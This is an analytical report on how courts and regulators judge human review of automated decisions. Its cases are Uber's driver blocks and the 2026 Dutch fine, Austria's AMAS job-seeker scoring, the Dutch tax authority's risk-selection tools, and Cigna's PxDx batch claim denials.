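Uber responded to the order with more information about its human reviewers. The judge, R.A. Dudok van Heel, held that it had provided nothing about the solely automated part of the decision, which the drivers were entitled to understand. She rejected Uber's renewed argument that the decisions were not automated. She also declined to cap the payments and wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model.

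These payments punished Uber for failing to explain and did not compensate the drivers for lost work. Uber could stop them from growing by sending the information, without changing how its team reviews a flag.

### Fares, rides and deductions

Uber had a risk team, but the other appeal rulings of April 2023 dealt with systems in which nobody considers individual cases. One ruling concerned Ola, a competing taxi app whose software automatically deducted money from drivers for rides it classed as invalid. In 2021, the District Court had held that these deductions significantly affected drivers, and had ordered Ola to tell them the main criteria and the role each played. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first European judgment to recognise a right to an explanation under the GDPR.

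In 2021 the same court had refused to apply this reasoning to the way Uber matches passengers with drivers, because the drivers had not shown that the matching affected them significantly. In 2023 the Court of Appeal took a broader view and required Uber to explain how it sets fares and allocates rides, and Ola to explain its earnings profiles and fraud probability scores. A single fare matters little, but the judges reasoned that Uber applies its pricing system to every passenger, and that these decisions together determine what a driver can earn.

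Human review is hardly practical here, because no employee could approve every fare before a passenger sees it. If Article 22 applies, a platform therefore needs one of its exceptions. In 2026 WIE International alleged in *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the summary of a Dutch class action, that no exception covers Uber's pay and ride allocation. The foundation relies on a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48% of the drivers in its Dutch data set came to earn less per hour.

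### The fine of August 2026

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and announced on 21 August. It is the second-largest GDPR fine so far, after Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023. Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the fine concerns incidents between 2018 and 2022.

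The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. It extended the complaint in 2021. The CNIL passed the investigation to the AP because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands, and the two authorities cooperated on the decision. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for sending their data to the United States.

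According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the new fine covers temporary blocks on drivers suspected of fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Sterling reports that drivers were blocked, for example, when the software concluded that they had taken an unnecessary detour to raise the fare or had accepted trips without meaning to complete them. In all these cases the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention". It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

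The CNIL's list does not include permanent deactivations for fraud, the subject of the 2023 judgment. The fine thus covers an earlier step in Uber's process, the immediate block that the software could impose on a driver when it suspected fraud. The judgment covers the later review by the two employees in Kraków, when Uber had to decide whether to end the contract.

The legal problem differs too. In the court case, Uber had a reviewer but could not show that the reviewer influenced the decision. Uber might have won with the same workflow if its reviewers had done something and it had recorded what they did. The automatic blocks had no reviewer, so there was nothing to record. To comply, a company in that position has to involve a person before the block or bring the block within an exception and meet its conditions. It is also easier for a regulator to establish that there was no reviewer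 than for a court to judge how good a review was, because the regulator can ask the company how an account gets blocked and see whether the answer includes a person. Judging quality requires criteria, on which the AP itself had consulted the public in 2025.

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, told the press that a human should have looked at these decisions first. It adds that, according to the AP, Uber has since stopped the practice.

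An automatic block has some merit. If a driver is cheating passengers, each hour of waiting for a reviewer costs somebody money, so a quick suspension followed by a quick check may be a sensible compromise. The Commission's proposed looser contract exception would make it easier to justify. Whether the law treats such a block as serious depends largely on how long it lasts. The regulators stressed that blocked drivers cannot earn anything through the app. A driver loses little from an hour's block but may be unable to pay the rent after a week's.

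### Uber's reply and its appeal

Uber called the fine disproportionate and disputed parts of the findings. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and ways for drivers to challenge a suspension. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently close the suspended accounts without human review. Uber also denied the AP's finding that computers permanently removed some drivers with low ratings, saying it had never automated permanent deactivations.

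The company also argued that the case affected few people, since it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of them. But the count of 126 covers only one year of a period that ran from 2018 to 2022, and only one of the grounds for deactivation. It also leaves out temporary blocks for suspected fraud, which may have been far more common. According to PPC Land, the AP has not published a total. Nobody outside Uber and the regulators can therefore say how many drivers lost income.

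The number of people affected is one of the factors the GDPR lists for determining a fine. The company's size also matters, because the maximum is 4% of worldwide annual turnover. For Uber, that would have been about €1.78 billion on its 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion, and the AP imposed less than half of that.

Uber has appealed and is still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024. Companies have often had large GDPR fines reduced or annulled after years of litigation. The permanent deactivations for low ratings may be the hardest part of the case, because the two sides disagree about whether a person took part. If Uber can show that someone did, the judges will have to ask who that person was and what difference they made, as the Court of Appeal did in 2023.

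## The Austrian job centre algorithm and the advisers who may overrule it

Unlike the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which asked Uber for evidence of past reviews, Austrian judges had to assess human involvement in a system that never went into full use. The Public Employment Service (AMS in German) developed software called AMAS to estimate an unemployed person's chances of finding work, and let its advisers change the result. The data protection authority banned AMAS before the AMS could make it compulsory. The authority and two courts ruled four times in five years on whether the advisers would really be deciding.

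### What the software calculated

The judgment *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) lists ten inputs to the algorithm: age group, gender, country group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, previous career, regional labour market and time registered with the AMS.

*Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System* (Marte-Huainigg, 2020), a set of training slides for AMS staff, explained that the software compared each client with earlier clients who had similar characteristics and calculated how those people had fared. The categories were coarse, with three age groups and two occupational groups, services and production. University graduates were in the same education group as people who had only finished upper secondary school. The software could distinguish 81,000 combinations of characteristics, of which about 30,500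 had occurred, and only about 7,700 more than ten times. A client with an unusual history might therefore resemble only a handful of earlier clients.

The software estimated two probabilities for each client. The short-term figure was the probability of at least three months of unsubsidised work within the next seven months, and the long-term figure was the probability of at least six months of such work within two years. The software classed clients with a short-term figure of 66% or more as having high chances, those with a long-term figure below 25% as having low chances, and everyone else as in the middle. According to Marte-Huainigg, about 80% of the forecasts were correct.

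Her example is a 42-year-old electrical technician from Salzburg who had been out of work for nine to twelve months. His short-term figure was 25% and his long-term figure 36%, so the software put him in the middle group.

### What each group received

The AMS wanted to save money on people with high chances, who would probably find work without much help, and to focus its resources on the middle group. People in that group were to see their advisers more often and could receive every kind of support, including long training courses. For people with low chances, the AMS planned a separate counselling service that would try to stabilise their situation, or another offer that suited them better.

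According to PPC Land's report on the 2025 ruling, people in the low group could still get 90 to 95% of the support measures but not the expensive specialised training. If the technician's long-term figure had been 24%, he would have lost access to such a course unless his adviser disagreed with the rating. But the AMS supported disabled people and people over 50 regardless of their rating, and it put anyone under 25 with low chances in the middle group.

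Critics accused the system of discrimination because it used gender, age and citizenship to predict success. Marte-Huainigg replied that it revealed disadvantages in the labour market without causing them, and that most women were in the middle group, which received the most generous support. Her reply is fair for people whom a disadvantage moved from the high group to the middle, but not for those it moved from the middle to the low group, who lost a chance of training that might have offset the disadvantage.

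The client's file had a separate field for the adviser's own rating, next to the computer's. The adviser could enter a different group there and give her reasons.

### The ban and the first court ruling

On 16 August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using the system as of 1 January 2021, when it was to become compulsory, unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority argued mainly that profiling creates new information about a person, and that a public body needs a statute that expressly allows this. The law on the employment service described only its general tasks.

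The authority also argued that AMAS made automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. It conceded that internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but it did not think the guidelines bound the AMS, and nobody outside the AMS could check whether staff followed them. In individual cases, an adviser might rely on the software alone.

The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban on 18 December 2020. Relying on the wording of Article 22, it held that the article covers only decisions taken without any human intervention. The guidelines, which the court considered binding on the whole service, required an adviser to discuss the calculated chances with the client, record any disagreement and then decide. The court concluded that these requirements made the software a source of information for the adviser's decision.

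The authority had pointed out that the AMS had shortened its consultations, and argued that advisers would routinely adopt the computer's rating for lack of time. The court declined to examine this because it considered the lawfulness of a process separate from whether the organisation makes its staff follow the rules. That distinction makes sense when an employee misuses data against instructions, but it fits less well here, because an adviser who has ten minutes and accepts the rating is working within the conditions her employer set.

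### Final say and decisive influence

The authority appealed, and the Supreme Administrative Court waited for the SCHUFA judgment. It ruled two weeks later, on 21 December 2023, and agreed with the AMS on several points. It classified job counselling as a service, not an exercise of official power, and found that the existing law was a clear enough basis for processing the data, including health data.

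The court nevertheless overturned the first ruling because of Article 22. The judges applied the SCHUFA test of strong reliance to AMAS and held that the calculation would itself be an automated decision if it largely determined which group a client was placed in. The adviser's final say did not rule this out, since the bank in the SCHUFA case also had the final say on the loan. The judges applied the test even though the AMS, unlike SCHUFA, both calculated the score and acted on it.

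The AMS had instructed and trained its advisers not to accept the result without question. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof said that these measures might show that the grouping did not rest *solely* on the software, but that they did not rule out the software being *decisive*. An adviser could ask every client about health, housing and plans, think about the answers, and still choose the computer's group almost every time. An outsider could then predict her decision from the rating alone, even though she had not accepted it blindly.

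The judges did not say whether AMAS was decisive, because the lower court had not established which other factors advisers considered, how much weight they gave them, or what procedure the AMS had set for using the score. They sent the case back for an oral hearing.

The lawfulness of the whole system could depend on the advisers' role. Nobody claimed that the exceptions for contracts or consent applied, and the law on the employment service plainly contained no provision authorising automated decisions of this kind. If the score was decisive, the AMS would therefore have needed some other legal basis, which the lower court had not looked for.

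### The safeguards that the court accepted in 2025

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again decided in favour of the AMS, in case W256 2235360-1. According to PPC Land, the court found that the advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". It relied on seven features of how the AMS had organised the work: training, an interview before every assessment, the power and sometimes the duty to deviate from the score, corrections that the software could not overwrite, a contact person for doubtful cases, monitoring of the advisers, and an ombudsman in each office.

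Advisers were trained to look for information the software lacked, such as a person's motivation, debts, housing problems and detailed qualifications. This gave them a reason to disagree with its forecast. Few people can beat a statistical forecast by studying the same data for longer, but an adviser who learns that a client has just overcome an addiction has information that none of the ten inputs contains.

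She would normally learn it in the interview, which always preceded her assessment. The interview also let the client object. If the two still disagreed about the client's chances, the adviser had to record this in the support plan. The interview served the same purpose as the one that saved Uber's case against the third driver, but here it was a standard step for everybody.

The right to deviate gave advisers the authority to overrule the software, and the duty made it more likely that they would use it. If an adviser is only allowed to overrule the software, agreeing with it is always the safer choice, because nobody will ask her to explain it. Under a duty, she can also be at fault for leaving a wrong rating in place. The court said advisers had this power in each individual case, but the March 2020 version of the system had exceptions. Marte-Huainigg listed two: ratings that followed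 from a fixed rule, such as the rule for people under 18, and cases in which a "perspective check", an extra step for people at risk of a low rating, produced a different result from the adviser's. Neither exception made the computer's score decisive.

The software recalculated the ratings every month, but it could not overwrite an adviser's correction. Without this protection, an adviser might have had to correct the same client's rating twelve times a year, and many would probably have given up.

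The contact person, called an AMAS representative, checked whether a rating was plausible when an adviser doubted it. Advisers could also read a short text on the client's rating, but about 30% of clients had none, because the service wrote them only for people with complete data for the previous four years. Those without a text were young people, recent immigrants and people with fragmented careers, whose ratings an adviser might have most reason to question. For them the representative was the better source of help. The slides also warned that the characteristics named in a text were conspicuous but had not caused the rating. An adviser could read that a client's long unemployment stood out without learning how much it had lowered the figure.

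Monitoring was the only safeguard that dealt directly with what advisers did. The offices recorded changes to ratings, so managers could step in if an adviser routinely accepted the computer's suggestions. Like any override rate, the figure needs interpretation, but the AMS could at least compare it with the forecasts' error rate. If about one forecast in five was wrong, an adviser who never changed a rating was either deferring to the software or unable to tell which forecasts were wrong, and either way she added little.

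The ombudsman handled complaints after the event. This mattered more than in an ordinary dispute with a public body, because Austrian law gives nobody a legal claim to a particular support plan or training course, as the Verwaltungsgerichtshof noted. A client with a low rating therefore had no formal decision to appeal against. In September 2026 Austria's lower house voted to let authorities issue formal decisions without any human involvement, and Heute's *KI statt Beamte* reports that people can have such a decision set aside by objecting within two weeks. This reform would not give such clients an appeal, because a rating by the employment service is not a formal decision of this type. An ombudsman can make up for the missing appeal only if she can get the rating changed, or at least have another adviser look at the case.

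### Rules on paper and conduct in the office

The court found "no indications" that advisers would use the score as a decisive factor despite the guidelines and controls. The judges were predicting how advisers across the country would behave once they all had to use the system, because the AMS had used it only in a voluntary pilot.

There is a good defence of this approach. The authority had banned the system before its launch, so a court reviewing the ban had to work largely from the plan. The Supreme Administrative Court had itself asked which procedure the AMS intended advisers to follow. If only proven conduct counted, no organisation could show in advance that its reviewers would be independent, and it would have to run its system unlawfully to get the evidence.

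But the pilot had begun at the end of 2018, so there could have been some evidence of how advisers used the system. BMASGK's *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), a leaflet from the social affairs ministry, promised that a recognised research institute would observe the system in practice from that year and report regularly. In March 2020 the training slides still listed preparations for this research among the next steps. Then, in the autumn of 2020, the AMS had to delete everything connected with AMAS because of the ban, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports. Five years later, presumably little remained to show how often advisers had changed a rating and why. Even complete records would have had limited value, since advisers in a voluntary trial may treat a tool differently from colleagues who have to use it in every consultation.

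The Amsterdam and Vienna courts treated missing evidence in opposite ways. Uber lost because it could not show that its employees had influenced the outcome, while the AMS won because nothing suggested that its advisers would fail to do so. The difference is partly justified, because three drivers had lost their accounts and disputed Uber's review, whereas no job seeker was a party to the Austrian case. The AMS also described its safeguards in far more detail than Uber described its risk team. But a lack of evidence against the AMS is weaker than the demonstration of compliance that the GDPR requires.

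Conditional approval would have suited the situation better than a ban or unconditional approval. The authority could, for example, have allowed a launch in a few regions and, after a year, asked for the monitoring data that the AMS would have been collecting anyway.

In the performance targets for 2020, only the computer's ratings counted. This organisational fact points the other way and is not among those that PPC Land reports from the ruling. The target for the effectiveness of training covered only the middle group. If an adviser had moved a client from the low group to the middle and got him a place on a course, and he had then found a job, the office would have received no credit towards this target, because the statistics still classed him as having low chances. The office would have received credit if she had given the place to somebody the software rated as middle.

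Offices therefore had a reason to assign courses according to the computer's groups, despite what the guidelines said about independent judgment. The AMS may have had a sensible reason for the rule. If advisers' ratings had counted, an office could have improved its figures by moving its hardest cases into the low group, which the target left out. Marte-Huainigg also described the arrangement as current, so it might have changed before the nationwide launch. Still, a court assessing whether advisers will overrule a score should consider how doing so affects their results.

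### The argument about unconscious deference

Citing expert reports, the authority objected that automation bias could shape an adviser's view even if she had completed the training, held the interview and sincerely believed that she had decided for herself. Instructing her to be independent does little to counter an influence she does not notice.

The court replied that the AMS had taken enough measures to prevent this and correct it where it occurred. Those measures are a reasonable response to carelessness, but they only partly address automation bias. Training may make advisers more alert. Monitoring can identify an adviser who never changes a rating, but not one who changes a few obvious ones and accepts the algorithm's rating in every doubtful case.

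The order of the steps may matter more. The training slides called the software a "second opinion", and NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a German presentation on AI in public administration, repeats the phrase in its list of the Austrian safeguards. But the rating usually appeared in a new client's file the day after registration, and the service's guidelines described it as a starting point for the conversation. An adviser would thus often have known the client's assigned group before she had asked any questions and formed a first opinion of her own.

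The AMS did try to keep the number in the background. Its guidance on answering clients' questions, *Arbeitsmarktchancen*, told advisers to focus the interview on the client's possibilities and not on the group or the percentages. Hiding the rating until the adviser had entered her own would have been a stronger measure, and a small change, since the file already had separate fields for the two. Managers could then have compared her first view with her final one to see how often she changed her mind after seeing the software's rating. This would have taken more time, however, and one of the system's aims was to clarify a new client's situation quickly.

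The form of the output also made it easy for advisers to defer to the software. It sorted clients into the same three groups from which the adviser had to choose, so she could accept its answer as her decision. NEGZ says that in public bodies generally, the closer AI comes to the final decision, the more likely its output is to guide that decision. If the software had listed a client's main obstacles to finding work without naming a group, the adviser would have had to choose the group herself.

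The authority's argument relies on a general tendency to follow scores, which is weak evidence about these particular advisers, who had met the client and had information the software lacked. If a court accepted the tendency as sufficient proof, organisations would gain nothing by training their staff well. The legal test is also whether the score is decisive, and a score can influence many ratings without deciding most of them. The right response to the expert reports would have been to measure how strongly the advisers relied on the score, but the ban prevented that.

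### A victory without a system

The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, says the decision supports the tool's continued use, but the tool had already been deleted. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said that the deletion had wiped out almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million and that the service would not revive the tool.

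According to VOL.AT, Kopf added that one would probably use AI today instead of the earlier regression calculations. The seven safeguards would not transfer to such a system unchanged. An AMAS representative could check a rating by looking through ten known inputs for a wrong entry, such as an outdated job offer. If a model used a client's whole file, she would find it much harder to tell which information had produced the rating, and advisers would have fewer facts of their own with which to challenge it.

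## The Dutch tax authority and its hundred selection tools

The Austrian advisers were supposed to meet every client, whatever the software predicted, but at the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, software determines whether an official looks at a case. It checks every income tax return against selection rules. If no rule applies, the return takes what the tax authority calls the green lane, and the software issues the assessment from the figures that the taxpayer, her bank and her employer supplied. If a rule applies, an official checks the return first and may ask questions, correct it or accept it as it stands.

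Public bodies call this risk selection. Many of the rules rest on general assumptions, for example that people who have just bought their first home often make mistakes. A tax rule sends the people it selects to a human reviewer, whereas the employer's filter in the SCHUFA discussion kept 480 of 500 applications from being read by anyone.

### The advice of October 2024

According to the tax authority's project plan, *PID Selectie-instrumenten* (2025), the Dutch government's lawyer interpreted the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR broadly in March 2024. Dutch law lets public bodies fully automate decisions, but not decisions based on profiling. On a broad reading, the tax authority might therefore have needed a new law for its selection tools. The responsible state secretary put the question to the data protection authority, the AP.

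The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) answered with its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), which read most of the terms in Article 22 broadly. A rule that selects deductions above a certain amount is profiling if the amount was chosen because people tend to make mistakes above it, but not if it was chosen because a different statutory rate applies above it. Software that marks 1% of returns as risky also profiles the other 99% as low risk. The AP concluded that sending a return to an official, or not sending it, is itself a decision based on profiling.

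Article 22 only prohibits such a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects, and the AP was more lenient on this point. A return in the green lane leads to an assessment that has legal effect and that no human has seen. But the Dutch exemption covers it, because its amount is based on the taxpayer's own figures, not her risk profile. An assessment after a manual check is not solely automated, because the official finds out whether the assumption behind the rule holds for this taxpayer. If the new homeowner filled in everything correctly, the suspicion ends. The AP made an exception for cases where the official does not know how the rule works.

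It concluded that public bodies may use risk selection without a specific law if they meet five conditions. They must investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, and check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway. Significant effects may follow only after meaningful human intervention, and the selection may not automatically have other significant effects. The person concerned must also be able to learn about the selection. If the computer in effect decides who gets a home visit, for example, the public body needs a specific law.

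The official is thus in the loop for the assessment but not for the selection. He can clear a taxpayer whom the software wrongly flagged, but he never sees the returns it did not flag. Some of those contain mistakes that cost the taxpayer money, such as a forgotten deduction. The AP wrote that the software should also look for signs of these mistakes, and not only protect the state.

### What the tax authority reported in 2025

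The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) had not investigated the tax authority's practice before it gave this advice. In March 2025 the AP asked for details of every selection tool, and on 8 August it sent its findings in its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025). The tax authority was using more than 100 tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s.

According to the tax authority's answers, humans intervened after the selection for more than three quarters of the tools and did not for almost 15%. For the rest, nobody knew. Five weeks earlier, in *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen*, two state secretaries had told parliament that, as far as they knew, consequences in government practice always came after meaningful human intervention (Van Nispen, Van Marum and Struycken, 2025).

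A tool without human intervention is not necessarily unlawful, because a selection with no significant effect does not require it. The AP therefore told the tax authority to examine the effects of each of these tools. It also did not accept the larger number of tools with reported human intervention as proof of compliance, and asked the tax authority to assess whether that intervention was meaningful, so that a person's assessment rather than the computer's determines the consequences. The AP set the same requirements as the Working Party for the official's data, competence and authority, but added that a decision made under time pressure or with a confusing system may still count as solely automated.

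The tax authority had carried out a data protection impact assessment for fewer than 10% of the tools, and for more than 80% it had neither an assessment nor any known plan for one. Officials had based the selection criteria of 40% of the tools on general experience, and for almost 15% nobody had recorded where the criteria came from. These gaps also affect the human check, because an official can hardly test whether an assumption holds for a particular taxpayer if nobody wrote it down.

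### One rule under four headings

In July 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, published its guidance on meaningful human intervention. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a government notice, describes the guidance as a set of examples and questions about people, technology and design, process, and governance. The AP's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), lists the topics under each heading.

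In September 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the case of a woman whose tax return the software had selected automatically. The tax authority had corrected her return for an earlier year, and her deductions for care and travel costs were high for her income.

The draft's discussion of people starts with what they can contribute that an algorithm cannot. An official would recognise that a huge amount comes from a misplaced comma, or know that an address field is empty because the address is protected. For the care-cost rule, an auditor would ask whether the official can see why the tax authority corrected the earlier return, because a missing receipt suggests something different from an invented expense. The auditor would also ask whether the official may phone the taxpayer and whether he knows enough about medical deductions to accept an unusual one.

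**Technology and design** covers automation bias and its opposite, a reluctance to trust algorithms even when they are right. It also covers the interface, the amount and order of the data, and routine. The auditor would check whether the official's screen opens with the receipts or with the words "corrected last year". The order matters for the same reason as it did for the Austrian advisers, who would often have known a client's rating before the interview. She would also check whether the screen gives the reason for the selection or only a risk label, which the official could not test against the file.

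**Process** covers timing, workload, authority and support. The auditor would want to know how many selected returns the official handles a day and whom he can ask about a difficult one. She would also compare the effort of correcting a return with that of accepting it. If he can correct a selected return by himself but needs a manager's approval to accept it, the process favours agreeing with the software. She would also check that no assessment goes out automatically while the return is still waiting for him.

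The last heading, governance, covers implementation, training, and testing and monitoring. The auditor would ask who wrote the rule, on what evidence, and when anyone last reviewed it. The AP expects the tax authority to show that risk selection helps it find more violations than random checks alone would, and recommends a random sample for comparison. Suppose officials correct 30 of every 100 returns that the care-cost rule selects, and 28 of every 100 in the random sample. The rule would then find hardly more errors than random selection, and the tax authority would struggle to justify checking people with high medical costs more often than others.

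Almost all these questions concern the official's post or the steps of his work. The draft sets no pass mark, and the AP stressed that it is not a checklist. An auditor who found a well-designed screen and four minutes per return would still have to judge whether the check was meaningful.

### The plan and the dispute over a definition

The AP asked for a plan by 1 December 2025, and the tax authority delivered it on that day. The plan covers 102 tools and provides for tests of each rule, each tool and the process around it. A central team of experts takes part in the first tests so that departments judge similar tools consistently. The plan does not cover the customs and benefits services. It also expressly excludes repairing past decisions, so the project itself will not help a taxpayer whom an unjustified rule singled out years ago.

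In its letter of 23 February 2026, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) called the tax authority's plan a solid basis for improvement but warned that delays could lead to heavier enforcement. In the annex, *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, the AP objected to the tax authority's definition of meaningful human intervention, which relied heavily on whether the official can sufficiently judge if a selection was justified. The AP said that the way the organisation arranges the intervention is essential, and referred to its guidance.

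The tax authority had some excuse, because the AP had used almost the same words in its 2024 advice. At that time the AP concentrated on what the official knew, and expected him to understand precisely how the rule worked. By August 2025 it accepted a general understanding, but also required that he have time, a clear system, complete data and the power to change the result. The later test seems better, because some of the tools contain more than 100 rules, which few officials could know precisely, and an official who understands a rule perfectly can still be too busy to question it.

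The tax authority planned to finish testing the riskiest tools by 31 December 2026 and to correct any defects after that. It did not expect to complete its updated list of tools until the end of that year. The AP asked for monthly reports and announced its own follow-up checks. It also planned a separate project for the second half of 2026 on how the tax authority informs people about selection.

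In June 2026 the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties) sent parliament a study of risk selection at several other public bodies, along with its policy response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026). The researchers found that an employee always handled the substance of a selected file before any decision with legal effects. The ministry described this as "always" meaningful human intervention, but did not address the question the AP had put to the tax authority, whether the employee's work determines the outcome. The study also collected first impressions and, as the ministry acknowledged, does not support general conclusions.

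The public bodies also said that their decisions do not mention risk selection, although some were working on this. A taxpayer who does not know that a rule selected her return has no reason to ask whether the official questioned the rule.

### Selection as a burden in itself

One objection to the AP's approach is that selection burdens the taxpayer whatever the official decides, even if a careful official can spare her a wrong assessment. She has to find receipts, answer questions and wait longer for her assessment. The official may check the whole return, not just the suspicious item, and a self-employed person may face a full audit of her books.

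In its 2024 advice, the AP had concluded that these effects are not normally significant. It reasoned that anyone who files a return must expect a check, and that Article 22 does not protect people from a greater chance of the tax authority discovering a mistake. The AP applied this even to a full audit of a business's books. However, it considered that effects can quickly become significant if they last, recur or spread to other contexts, for example when selection in one year leads to selection in the next, or when the tax authority automatically stores or shares the risk label. The tax authority would then have to change the rule or, if it needed the effect to fight fraud, obtain a specific law.

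This line is reasonable for a few questions about a receipt, but harder to accept for a full audit, which could take up days of a small trader's time. The distinction between single and repeated checks also shifts much of the problem away from the official. The AP's 2025 findings give the example of chronically ill or disabled people with high care costs and fairly low incomes, whom selection rules might affect year after year. The rule in the Amsterdam case could do this, because it selected returns partly on the basis of an earlier correction. Each year an official might check such a person's return conscientiously and accept it. None of these officials would be responsible for the series of checks, and only somebody who monitors the rule over several years could notice the pattern and change the rule.

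The legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt raised a different objection in the *Nederlands Juristenblad*, a law journal, in April 2025. According to Van Nispen and colleagues, she argued that the AP had overlooked the right to respect for private life, which the government may restrict only on the basis of legislation. She also found the five conditions hard to reconcile with Article 22, since they do not determine whether a decision rests solely on profiling. The state secretaries replied that the conditions apply to selection outside Article 22. They agreed that any interference with private life needs a clear and foreseeable law, and pointed to the statutes that give public bodies their tasks.

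The Austrian data protection authority had rejected a similar argument from the employment service, but the Supreme Administrative Court accepted it. A taxpayer can learn from a statute describing the tax authority's task that someone may check her return, but not that high care costs on a low income make a check more likely. The interior ministry has announced research into whether a specific legal basis for risk selection would protect people better.

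## American health insurers and the doctor who must sign

American health insurance rules often prescribe the reviewer's qualification, unlike the Dutch data protection authority, which wants a competent official to check a tax return but does not specify a qualification. Health insurers pay only for treatment that is medically necessary, and in many states a doctor must review a claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. Insurers employ doctors, called medical directors, to do this.

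Under section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code, only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request for care for reasons of medical necessity. The rule does not cover approvals, so a clerk or a computer can approve requests. Insurers often promise something similar in their policies. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), UnitedHealthcare's policies state that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive". Cigna promises that a medical director determines medical necessity.

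Rules of this kind specify who holds the post and what qualification it requires, but not how long the doctor spends on a case, what she sees or how her employer judges her work. Patients are suing both companies over whether the people named in the policies really made the decisions.

### Denials by the batch

In 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna had hired to find savings, developed it with his team more than a decade earlier. They listed tests and procedures with the illnesses for which Cigna would accept each one. Software checks every claim for a listed procedure against the list. If the diagnosis does not match, the claim goes into a batch for refusal, which a medical director signs electronically. Former Cigna doctors said they saw no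 patient records, and one said signing 50 refusals took ten seconds.

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, refused 121,000 in the first two months of that year, and two colleagues refused more than 80,000 and more than 63,000. At the average speed, Dopke's refusals would have taken about 40 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work, so whoever planned her workload is very unlikely to have expected her to read the files.

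Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. The doctors knew that Cigna tracked their case counts, though ProPublica did not report that the company set a quota.

The process saved money because an ordinary refusal, which required a nurse to screen the claim and a medical director to review it, could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had therefore simply paid many cheap claims. In 2014 it considered adding to the list a test for nerve damage that it had been paying for without review. Officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 refusals and save about $2.4 million a year, and they added the test.

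Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims. It also said that the reviews deny nobody care because they take place after treatment. It said the description of doctors refusing claims without examining them was incorrect, but declined to explain further. In court it described the article as "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

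The two accounts are partly compatible. Software that compares claims with a list can approve the matches and set aside the rest, and ProPublica could not establish how many claims fell into each group. But Cigna's explanation does not fit the nerve test, which the company was already paying for in every case.

Muney's own defence is more substantial. He said that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. Doctors arguably did decide these cases, for all patients at once, when they wrote the list. That approach is reasonable for a test that never helps people with a certain diagnosis, but much less suitable when the answer depends on the patient. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender.

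### One blood test from order to payment

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a 58-year-old physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, received a claim for $350.

PxDx blocked the claim. If anyone had made a medical judgment by this point, it was the person who decided which diagnoses justify a vitamin D test. That person knew nothing about van Terheyden and may have made that decision years earlier.

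Dopke then signed the letter telling van Terheyden that the test was not medically necessary. The decision was formally hers, but his claim was one of roughly 60,000 that she refused in a single month. If she worked the way her former colleagues described, she had no record of him in front of her, and any other medical director would have sent him the same letter.

He appealed, and in April 2022 a second Cigna doctor, Barry Brenner, upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. Brenner mentions the records in his letter, so somebody had presumably opened the file by then. He seems to have been the first person at Cigna to decide this particular patient's case. His decision was a poor one because a doctor cannot document a first deficiency without testing for it.

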